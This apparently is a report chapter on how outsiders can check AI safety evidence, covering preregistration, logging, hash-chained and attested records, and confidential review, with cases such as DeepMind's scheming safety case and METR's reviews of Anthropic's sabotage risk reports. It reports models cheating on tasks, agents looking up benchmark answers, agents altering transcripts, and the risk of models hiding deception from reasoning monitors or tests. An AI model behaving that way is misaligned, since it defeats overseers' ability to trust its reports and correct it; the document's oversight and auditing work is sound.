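A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when few patients have the disease. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the updated model flagged did not have sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so the same score can mean different things in different places.

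The researchers also followed Epic's advice to exclude people who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These people made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all cases. Readers can work this out only because the researchers published the exclusion rate.

The AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined, even when the model and the patients stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospital system, using three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

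These researchers could check Epic's interpretation themselves because hospitals could compare the model's scores with their own patients' records. But the first of these independent checks appeared about three years after the model's release, and in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

### Google DeepMind's scheming safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

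In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), six outsiders describe their review of the case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the group. They had limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

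Because the argument was published, the reviewers could follow each step and challenge its premises. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers looked for counter-examples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital started using faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

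At both companies, a single bad change got past the usual checks and reached an important system, even though staff weren't hiding anything. These were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about deliberate harm. But if an honest mistake can pass the checks, a deliberately harmful change that looks like a mistake might pass them too. The examples don't show that Gemini could cause such harm, but they weaken the argument that it would need exceptional stealth to do so.

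The reviewers had more trouble with the term "severe harm", which DeepMind's safety case did not define. In another paper, DeepMind had deliberately left the threshold open, calling it a matter for society. To continue, the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Under that definition, the CrowdStrike incident counts as severe harm but Knight Capital's $460 million loss does not. Without a definition from DeepMind, nobody can say whether either example refutes the premise.

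The reviewers also had no description of the system, so they could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search and Android. The reviewers therefore could not judge how much damage a failure might do.

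DeepMind said that "threat modelling and examples" supported the oversight premise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found only a short analogy with human employees, with no worked threat model or case study. Elsewhere, DeepMind outlined the threats that a model might sabotage code, research or decisions. The reviewers considered this outline a useful start, but too informal to show whether DeepMind had missed other threats.

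They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use. They also wanted DeepMind to state what behaviour would invalidate the safety case. The case relies on the model lacking some abilities that developers are trying to build, because models are more useful when they can plan and understand their situation.

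The reviewers praised the clear main claim, the thoughtful tests and the decision to release the tests openly. They found the case unusually explicit about its structure and some of its possible weaknesses, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the demanding standard for deployment. Some of their complaints concern the argument's format, which they measured against a method and a notation that Bloomfield helped to develop. These complaints seem less serious than the missing definitions.

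The reviewers had already identified many of the concerns when they first read the safety case individually. Much of their later work went into reconstructing what DeepMind had not supplied, such as a list of ways the model could cause harm. The reviewers say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

### When there is no test

Tests cannot replace every expert judgement. No test can show that a list of hazards is complete, or that a test track is similar enough to a town. Outside reviewers must also rely on judgement. Two members of the DeepMind review team tried to assess how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. The probabilities they needed were highly subjective, so the team reported verdicts such as "moderate" and "weak" instead of numbers. The two found that the exercise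 helped them look at the evidence from different angles, but they could not use its results directly.

Experts can make a judgement easier to check by writing down their reasons before they see anyone else's. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that reviewers each make their own assessment before reading the developer's or discussing it as a group. They believe this produces more varied ideas, but they did not measure the effect.

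There is little evidence that recording reasons makes systems safer. A safety case is a detailed record of reasons, and in *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins describe the evidence for its value as poor. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, so they have no obvious motive to undersell them. They consider confirmation bias a credible objection, but point out that few safety methods have better evidence, because controlled comparisons are so expensive. A more modest benefit of written reasons is that a reviewer can find mistakes in them, which isn't possible with only a signature.

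Predictions allow a stronger check. Suppose the shuttle's engineer says there is a 90% chance that it will stop in the next wet-road trial. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The engineer scores 0.01 if the shuttle stops and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the engineer always says 90% and the shuttle stops in nine trials out of ten, the average score is 0.09. If it stops in only six out of ten, the average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%.

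Training can improve people's forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed a four-year forecasting tournament on world events. Forecasters with about an hour of training were 6% to 11% more accurate than those without it. The gain was modest, and the questions soon had clear answers.

When experts are asked questions that may never have a clear answer, organisers can include others whose answers are already known and give more weight to the experts who do well on those. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) re-examined 33 studies that used this method, which Cooke devised. It scored the experts on some of the known questions and tested the resulting weights on the rest. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came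 from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did better on statistical accuracy alone.

Scoring can also reveal that a group of experts is less reliable than it seems, as it did in the Halden simulator study for analysts who predicted operators' errors. But scoring helps little with very rare events. If one engineer puts the chance of brake failure at one in 1,000 and another at one in a million, the first expects 100 stops without a failure about 90% of the time and the second nearly always, so 100 successful stops would hardly show whose estimate is better. The company could score both engineers on questions with quicker answers, such as stopping distances in the rain, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether skill at those predictions carries over to one-in-a-million failures.

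## Which practices make evidence reproducible?

If the shuttle company wants outsiders to be able to repeat its work, it has to decide what to record and document its scoring rule before the first track trial. After the trials, it can't recover data it didn't record or show that it chose the rule in advance.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

Suppose the company wants to claim that the shuttle stops by itself in at least 94% of trials. The rate is 93% if the company counts the four trials in which the safety driver braked as failures, and 94.9% if it leaves them out. If the company chooses between these rules after seeing the results, it is also choosing whether its claim holds.

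A developer that can choose which analysis to report is more likely to get a pass by luck as the number of analyses grows. Suppose a system is not safe enough and would pass any one analysis by luck 5% of the time. If its developer can run five independent analyses and report whichever it likes, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance would usually be lower than 23%, but still above 5%.

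Preregistration prevents a company from adjusting a test to fit its results. Before the test starts, the company writes down the claim, the method, the pass mark and the rule for exclusions, and gives an outsider a dated copy. Medicine provides some evidence that this matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, the year a public register of trials opened in the US, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, only two did. Registration is a plausible explanation, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out others, such as earlier drugs having already achieved the easy gains.

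Preregistration takes planning time, and no plan covers every surprise, but a company can still depart from its plan if it reports the change. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, registered a plan to have two people code each of at least 30 papers on AI alignment, the field that tries to keep AI systems' goals compatible with human values. The article reports only a pilot of ten papers, which Navaie coded alone, and readers can measure the shortfall because the plan is public.

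AI developers rarely commit in their safety reports to what evidence would overturn their conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard asks developers to state what evidence would overturn their conclusions and whether they registered this beforehand. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found no concrete statement of this kind in any of them.

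### Knowing which system produced the result

The record of each trial should identify the shuttle's software, hardware and settings, so that nobody cites or reruns the wrong version. The shuttle's maker can record a version number with almost no effort, but this is much harder for someone testing a system that another company runs and can change.

Most outsiders use AI models by sending requests to a named address on the internet. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with testing models this way. The hosting company Together AI switched its address for DeepSeek's R1 model to a newer version on the day that version came out, but kept the old name. Results from before and after the switch appear to describe the same model but aren't comparable. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to several hosts, could by default answer one request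 with a copy of a model that stores its numbers in 4 bits and the next with an 8-bit copy. The 4-bit copy is less precise, so a score could depend on which host answered.

The software around the model changes too. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed a setting that many agent programs relied on, and developers had to rewrite those programs before they could test the new models. Testers can keep all supporting software at fixed versions, but newer models may not work with those versions. Kapoor and colleagues found that they had to balance repeatability against keeping up with new models.

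A reviewer can check for unannounced model updates by rerunning a small set of saved tasks. Suppose a model got 90 of 100 tasks right in March and gets 70 right in June with the same settings. The standard error of that difference is about 5.5 points, so a 20-point drop is very unlikely to be chance. A three-point drop could easily be chance, so this check only detects large changes.

Once a developer withdraws a model, a reviewer can still read the old transcripts and recompute the score from them, but can't rerun the test or design a new one. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy. For other models, outsiders depend on the developer. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes later reruns possible but doesn't give reviewers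 the right to run them. Models that never leave the developer can be just as hard to retest. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not use the internal model behind most of it.

### Keeping everything in one log

To rerun a test, a reviewer needs its inputs, settings, code and raw outputs. If the company keeps these in different places, some will probably go missing, and the reviewer may not be able to tell which settings produced which output. A single log that the test software writes automatically avoids both problems.

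*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing language models, keeps a log of each test. The institute's *Log Files* lists what a log records: the task, the model, the settings, and the input, output, correct answer and score for every item. Inspect also writes a log when a test crashes or someone stops it partway. If the tester then resumes the test, Inspect creates a new log and leaves the old one in place. A reviewer can use one command to extract the settings from a log and another to start the same test again.

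Inspect also has a function for correcting scores. It keeps the old score and can record who changed it and why, for example because of a bug in the automatic grader. This helps an honest team track its corrections, but whoever holds the file can rewrite it without using that function.

By default, Inspect saves the exact request and reply for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that produced errors. To confirm that every request used the stated settings, a reviewer needs all of them, so the tester has to turn on full logging before starting. This takes more storage, and logs can run to several gigabytes, though recent versions of Inspect use about a tenth of the space that earlier ones did for typical agent tests.

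With a common format, reviewers also don't need the author's own software. Transluce's documentation page *Inspect* explains how to load these logs into Docent, a separate tool for analysing transcripts. Someone still has to explain any private labels in the data, like the shuttle's "mode 3".

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the project that encountered the silent updates, is a good example of how useful released logs can be. Kapoor and colleagues published every log from 21,730 AI agent runs, which covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000, or just under $2 a run.

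Kapoor and colleagues read the agents' logs and found problems that the scores did not show. TAU-bench tests agents on airline customer service, and its official code included an agent whose instructions contained examples from the test. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded that agent's results. They also saw agents on TAU-bench book flights with the wrong credit card, which the benchmark scores the same as a harmless mistake. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the published answers.

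They used Docent to search 1,634 of the transcripts and checked a sample of the passages it flagged. Because the logs are public, others can look for passages that Docent missed.

Other researchers have already reused HAL's data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses the task-by-task scores, which by then covered 29,923 runs with 54 models. Repeating those runs at HAL's original average cost would take about $55,000.

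### Reporting failures and gaps

Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the system's ability. If an AI agent exceeds its provider's request limit and its software doesn't report the error, the test harness marks the task as wrong. This makes the model look weaker than it is, as a faulty test item can. On three HAL benchmarks, agents encountered at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in about 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, but a reviewer can check only if the tester kept and reported those runs.

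A tester should also report how uncertain the score is, ideally after running the test several times. Repeats are expensive, and Kapoor and colleagues could afford only one run for most of their tests. On one of their benchmarks, which had 50 tasks, a score of 50% would have a standard error of about seven points, so a ten-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

Reporting what is missing takes much less work. Kapoor and colleagues report that they based their main analysis on 142 of their 186 sets of runs because the other 44 belonged to unfinished comparisons. They also say they never tested Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because that alone would have cost about $20,000. Readers can then see that a model was left out because of the cost, not because it did badly.

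STREAM is a 28-item checklist for reporting model tests. The items include the exact model version, the number of test questions, the number of runs, the uncertainty, the methods used to get the best performance out of the model, and how human experts did on the same test. At most 23 items apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as describing either the human graders or the automatic grader. McCaslin and colleagues developed the list with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they provide a three-page template.

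Reed and colleagues checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published a few months before the standard. Of the standard's 23 items, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven, which included an example question and a full account of how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities. Individual tests were documented less completely. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met five of 19.

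On a test of practical virology, Google DeepMind reported the uncertainty but not the score of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported the experts' score but not the uncertainty. Each company could have improved its report by adding the figure it left out.

The same virology test shows how a missing detail can hide a result. OpenAI used a version in which the models had to choose the one correct answer from several options. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model looked no more capable than the old one. SecureBio, which created the test, later tested both models on the version it recommends, in which they had to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers also needed to know that a harder one existed and that the easier one might no longer distinguish between strong models.

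Deciding whether a report meets an item takes some judgement. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, the group then settled their disagreements, and the companies could comment before publication. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, so they were not neutral about its value. Their comparison can't show whether the standard improves reporting, because the reports came before the standard. The scores measure how well developers describe their tests, so a badly designed test could score full marks. McCaslin and colleagues add that even a very detailed report may not allow a rerun if the model or the test is private.

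### A rerun before release

People who wrote a procedure are unlikely to notice missing steps because they already know them. An outsider who follows the incomplete procedure will soon get stuck or get a different answer. If this happens before publication, the company can still correct the result or the instructions.

Calculations can be very quick to rerun. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) published the code for a numerical model of AI audits, which reproduces all their figures in under two minutes. Taiko Toeda, who works for a company in Tokyo, ran it and pointed out that a number they had used as an estimate was only an upper limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander then corrected the paper. Toeda had to check the reasoning as well as the output, because the original arithmetic was right.

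Physical trials and large AI tests are expensive to repeat, and outsiders need time and access to the system. This may be why independent checks seem rare in AI safety research. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share citing such checks could still be as high as 28%, and papers may have received checks that they don't cite. Navaie proposes a voluntary code of conduct under which researchers would commission at least one independent and deliberately hostile replication of every major safety claim.

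ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories. An outside accreditation body uses it to assess whether a laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment, valid methods and adequate records. The standard also requires the laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories where possible.

In a typical comparison, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories. Each measures it without knowing the others' results, and the organiser calculates a score for each laboratory:

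*z* = (laboratory's result − reference value) / expected spread between laboratories.

When several laboratories run the same test, each laboratory's score is the difference between its result and the reference value, divided by the expected spread. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a score of 3 or more, or −3 or less, means the laboratory should look for a fault. Suppose several laboratories measure the stopping distance of the same shuttle on the same wet surface. The reference distance is 7.2 metres and the expected spread is 0.2 metres. A laboratory that reports 7.8 metres has a score of 3 and should check its equipment and procedure.

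Comparisons between laboratories show how closely competent ones can be expected to agree. In 1980, the chemist William Horwitz found from more than 150 comparisons of food tests that the spread in results depended mainly on the concentration of the substance being measured. The spread was about 2% of the result for a pure substance and about 16% at one part per million. A reviewer who knows this won't mistake a 10% difference between laboratories at one part per million for an error.

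Accreditation requires fees, staff time and regular inspections. It covers a laboratory's competence at specific tests, so it cannot show that those tests are the right ones for a safety claim. AI evaluation has no equally established system. The nearest equivalent may be the joint tests begun in November 2024, in which government AI institutes from several countries test the same model and compare results.

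### Protecting a log with three entries

The company could follow all of these practices and still alter a record before the reviewer arrives. Suppose its log has three entries, showing that the shuttle stopped in trials 41 and 43 but not in trial 42, and the company would like trial 42 to be a success.

A digest is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a record, and it makes changes to that record detectable. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the record is one line of text or an hour of video. The same record always gives the same digest, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same digest. If a company changes "did not stop" to "stopped" in a record, the record no longer matches its original digest.

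But a company that keeps the digests itself can replace an entry and its digest, or delete both. Chaining makes this harder by calculating each new digest from the new entry and the previous digest, so every digest depends on all the entries before it. The table shows how changing the second entry affects the digests, using invented four-character examples.

| Entry | Original log | Digest | Altered log | Digest |
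|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trial 41: stopped | 7c1e | Trial 41: stopped | 7c1e |
| 2 | Trial 42: did not stop | b904 | Trial 42: stopped | 2fd3 |
| 3 | Trial 43: stopped | 58aa | Trial 43: stopped | e617 |

The third digest changes even though the third entry doesn't. It would also change if the company deleted the second entry. Someone who knows the original last digest can therefore check the whole log, but the company could still recalculate the chain and present the altered version as the original to anyone who doesn't know it.

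To prevent that, the company sends the latest digest to an outside witness after each day's trials. The witness stores "58aa" with the date and does not need to see the entries. Months later, a reviewer recalculates the chain from the log, gets "e617" instead, and knows that something has changed. If there are several witnesses, they need to compare the digests they received, because the company could send a different one to each.

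This method requires very few resources and is already widely used on the web. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and public logs of those certificates let anyone check that nobody has secretly removed or changed an entry. The logs arrange the digests in a branching tree instead of a chain, so a reader can check one certificate without downloading the whole log.

A witness cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. If a technician falsely records trial 42 as a stop on the day of the trial, the chain preserves that entry. Attested execution addresses this by using hardware to certify which program wrote the log. The recording program runs in a protected part of a chip, where the computer's owner can't interfere with it. As the program loads, the chip calculates its digest and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The program signs each entry with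 its own key, which the chip's signed statement links to the program. A technician can't sign an entry typed in by hand. The reviewer checks that the program's digest matches the published code and that all three entries have valid signatures.

The technician could still feed the recorder a signal from another trial. Ghanem and Al-Bander also note that attestation proves which program ran, but not that it behaved correctly, and that everyone has to trust the chip. They mention a package of AI safety rules that loaded with most of its rules missing. Attestation alone would not have revealed this, so the reviewer needs a record of which rules were active.

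### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading evidence about AI agents from 0 to 3, according to who could have altered it without a reviewer noticing.

| Grade | Evidence | What a reviewer could detect | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent's own account of what it did | No alterations | Common |
| 1 | Logs that the provider keeps | Changes by the agent | Common |
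| 2 | Signed logs whose digests an outside witness holds | Later changes by the operator or provider as well | Witnessed logs are routine for web certificates; their use for AI agents is mostly a proposal |
| 3 | Records from attested execution | Invented records as well | Chips with this feature exist, and researchers have used it for AI benchmark tests; its use for agents in service is a proposal |

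No grade accounts for a compromised chip. The evidence for a conclusion gets the grade of the lowest-graded record the conclusion depends on, so one unsigned log can lower a set of attested records to grade 1. An ordinary Inspect log would probably be grade 1 if the model under test can't edit it. The transcripts that agents at OpenAI had altered would not qualify for grade 1.

The gain from each step depends on what the reviewer suspects. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model, an auditor who has only the provider's logs cannot detect an operator who rewrites them, however independent the auditor is. Moving from grade 2 to grade 3 made no difference, because none of the four problems they modelled involved inventing records from the start. When they considered adding that problem, every audit below grade 3 failed to detect it. These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from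 measurements of real audits.

Higher grades have drawbacks besides the hardware they require. Logs of an agent's work may contain personal data, and a record that nobody can alter is harder to correct or erase. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest protecting only the records that a conclusion depends on. They describe their minimum grades for different levels of risk as placeholders until someone measures how well the scheme works.

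### An unaltered record can still be partial

If the shuttle's recorder captured only the first 30 seconds and the pedestrian stepped out after 35, the reviewer could not tell from the file whether the shuttle stopped, even though the file would have a correct digest, a witness and a valid signature from the chip.

Ghanem and Al-Bander's evidence that digests are sometimes calculated from incomplete content comes from Certisyn, a company that provides verification tools. Certisyn read 3,413 public web addresses a total of 4,734 times and calculated digests of what it received. It had to exclude 82 addresses, or 2.4%, because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of these cases, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most its software would accept. The other eight exceeded that limit when the software unpacked compressed data that it had already cut off. The digests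 would have been correct for the part Certisyn received, but they could not show that anything was missing.

Certisyn also found 298 pages whose digests had changed between readings. Of these, 294 still had the same length, so comparing only the lengths would have missed nearly 99% of the changes. The results show that a digest and a check for completeness detect different problems. They are the company's own figures and concern web pages, so they don't show how often safety records are incomplete.

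Certisyn proposed a remedy called declared scope, which Ghanem and Al-Bander adopted. Each important record includes a statement of whether the recording finished, which set of events it came from, and what its author left out and why. For the track trials, the company might state that all recordings ran to the end, that they come from the full set of trials begun between 3 and 14 March, and that it left out four of those trials because the safety driver braked. If a record has no such statement, a reviewer may use it only as evidence about the part it shows. An audit report would also give the share of important records that include the statement.

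Declared scope is separate from the four grades because someone can tamper with a complete record, and a record attested by a chip can still be incomplete. Both the grades and declared scope are proposals with little use so far. Ghanem and Al-Bander report one outside application, by Certisyn, which graded its own records at 2.

An author's statement may be mistaken or dishonest, but a reviewer can check it against a record that the author doesn't control. For example, if the owner of a test track billed a company for 210 trials and the company's log accounts for 204, the reviewer can ask about the other six.

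## How can outsiders review evidence that must stay confidential?

The shuttle company has reasons not to publish all of its evidence. A competitor could copy the braking code. Videos from the route show people who never agreed to be filmed. A test report that explains how to blind the sensors would help anyone who wanted to cause a crash. AI developers have the same kinds of secrets, and some of their test records are dangerous, such as a transcript in which a model gives accurate advice on growing a pathogen.

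A company can also use the reasons for confidentiality as excuses to withhold evidence. If it replaces a page with the words "trade secret", the public can't tell whether the page held source code or a failed test. Someone outside the company therefore has to read the page and report on it without revealing its confidential details.

### Showing the evidence to a few people

Companies have several ways to do this, and they can combine them.

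| Arrangement | What outsiders get | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted publication | The report, with some passages removed | Whatever was in the gaps |
| A reviewer who sees the full text | The whole report, usually under a nondisclosure agreement | Anything the company never wrote down |
| On-site access | Internal records, code and staff at the company's offices | Records and staff the company doesn't offer, or that nobody has time for |
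| Secure remote access | A connection to records that stay on the company's computers | Anything the permitted searches don't look for |
| The reviewer's own tests | Use of the system itself | How the company built the system and what it does in private use |

With secure remote access, a reviewer could write a program that counts the shuttle's stops. The company's computer would run the program on the raw video and return only the totals. This would keep pedestrians' faces private, but the reviewer would also miss anything the program wasn't written to detect, such as the safety driver's foot on the brake.

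Reviewers who design their own tests may still need permission to publish the results. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had remote access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. But METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

On-site access tends to come with the strictest conditions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms under which METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose whether it had, so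 readers can't tell whether anything was removed, as they could if redactions were marked.

Reviewers don't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that METR did without any company involvement. METR therefore has full control over what it publishes, but no access to the developers' internal records.

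### How METR questioned Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR the full draft of a report on sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that the models posed a very low "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the next two months.

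METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model trained this way might stop writing about deception but still deceive people, and anyone monitoring its reasoning would see nothing wrong. Anthropic first replied that it had put only negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report.

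This was discovered by asking a specific question of people who could look up the answer. A closer reading of the draft would probably not have revealed it, because Anthropic itself seems not to have known.

METR's other checks were weaker. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to find out whether they would give the same ones. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, but METR interviewed only one person before it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model.

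An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version lists 12, some of them new and three of them significant. METR removed many of the original issues because Anthropic had changed its report. METR agreed that the risk was low. It published its list of assumptions, but Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

### Five redactions

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version of its report, and METR read all five. It judged them by four criteria:

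- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether Anthropic's public reason for each redaction was accurate.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing text had any bearing on METR's disagreements with the report.

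Anthropic said four of the five redactions protected intellectual property. METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic's reason for the fifth was public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would have been more accurate. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside.

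Materiality is probably the most useful of these criteria for the public, who mainly want to know whether the missing text would change the conclusions. METR says the redacted information did not greatly influence its conclusions.

But METR applied the criteria only to text that Anthropic had put in the report and then removed. Anthropic also gave METR a lot of information in private messages, and METR did not review whether each of those facts belonged in the public version. A developer can therefore keep its redactions few and reasonable by never putting sensitive information in the report.

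### Fifteen claims and a staff survey

METR rated 15 of the report's claims, including Anthropic's overall conclusion, its assessment of the risk from each of eight kinds of sabotage, and four general arguments about the model.

| What METR rated | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Adequacy of information: does Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, without leaving gaps it could easily fill? | Sufficient for 14 claims; not applicable to one |
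| Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim? | Sufficient for eight; significant issues with seven |
| Agreement: is the claim well supported, by this evidence or any other? | Agree with 10; mostly agree with four; uncertain about one |

The full marks for adequacy mean only that Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, which it could have done even if the evidence was weak. METR found significant issues with the reasoning behind the overall conclusion, but agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It says it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that someone deciding whether to release a model would not have.

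METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It suspected that the model could recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it thought they might have missed something worse. In its own measurements, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model, Opus 4.5, in five, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

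METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

METR compared this with the figures in Anthropic's system card, the document published with the model. Three of the 16 had originally said that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but could not tell how much. If Anthropic followed up only with the people who had said yes, this could only reduce the number of yes answers.

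The follow-up reduced the count from five out of 16 (31%) to none. METR classed the wording of the survey result as a minor issue. It was more concerned that a small survey would not reliably detect a dangerous new ability, whatever the answers. It wanted tests difficult enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

Apollo Research, another outside group, declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, its list of tests.

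### Questions settled in private

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led METR to drop or downgrade an objection. For example, METR asked why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had, since the improvement was weak evidence without an explanation. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the objection, but the public still doesn't know the cause.

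METR had also raised a significant issue about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for such tasks. After Anthropic shared more results, METR downgraded the issue to minor. In the same exchange, METR learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, although a basic manual check suggested that these were no worse than the others.

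Sometimes a private answer raised a new doubt. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

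Anthropic revised its report after METR's first review, and METR then wrote a second review that dropped nine issues, two of them significant. METR recommends reading the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Although the revised report gives a better account of the evidence, the original shows what Anthropic was prepared to rely on before METR objected.

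### What the public can check

Anyone can check METR's objection to the survey, because the public system card includes the original answers. Readers can also follow METR's reasoning and compare its two reviews. But they cannot check its judgement of the five redacted passages or of Anthropic's private answers.

In one case, readers can see that METR and Anthropic disagreed but not the facts behind the disagreement. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be much less trustworthy than Opus 4.5 because the two models were similar enough. METR knew from private messages how Anthropic had changed the model's scale and training, and thought the changes might be too large for that argument to hold. Before publication, METR reworded its description of an issue to reveal less about those changes. It says this was the only redaction and that no major conclusion depended on it.

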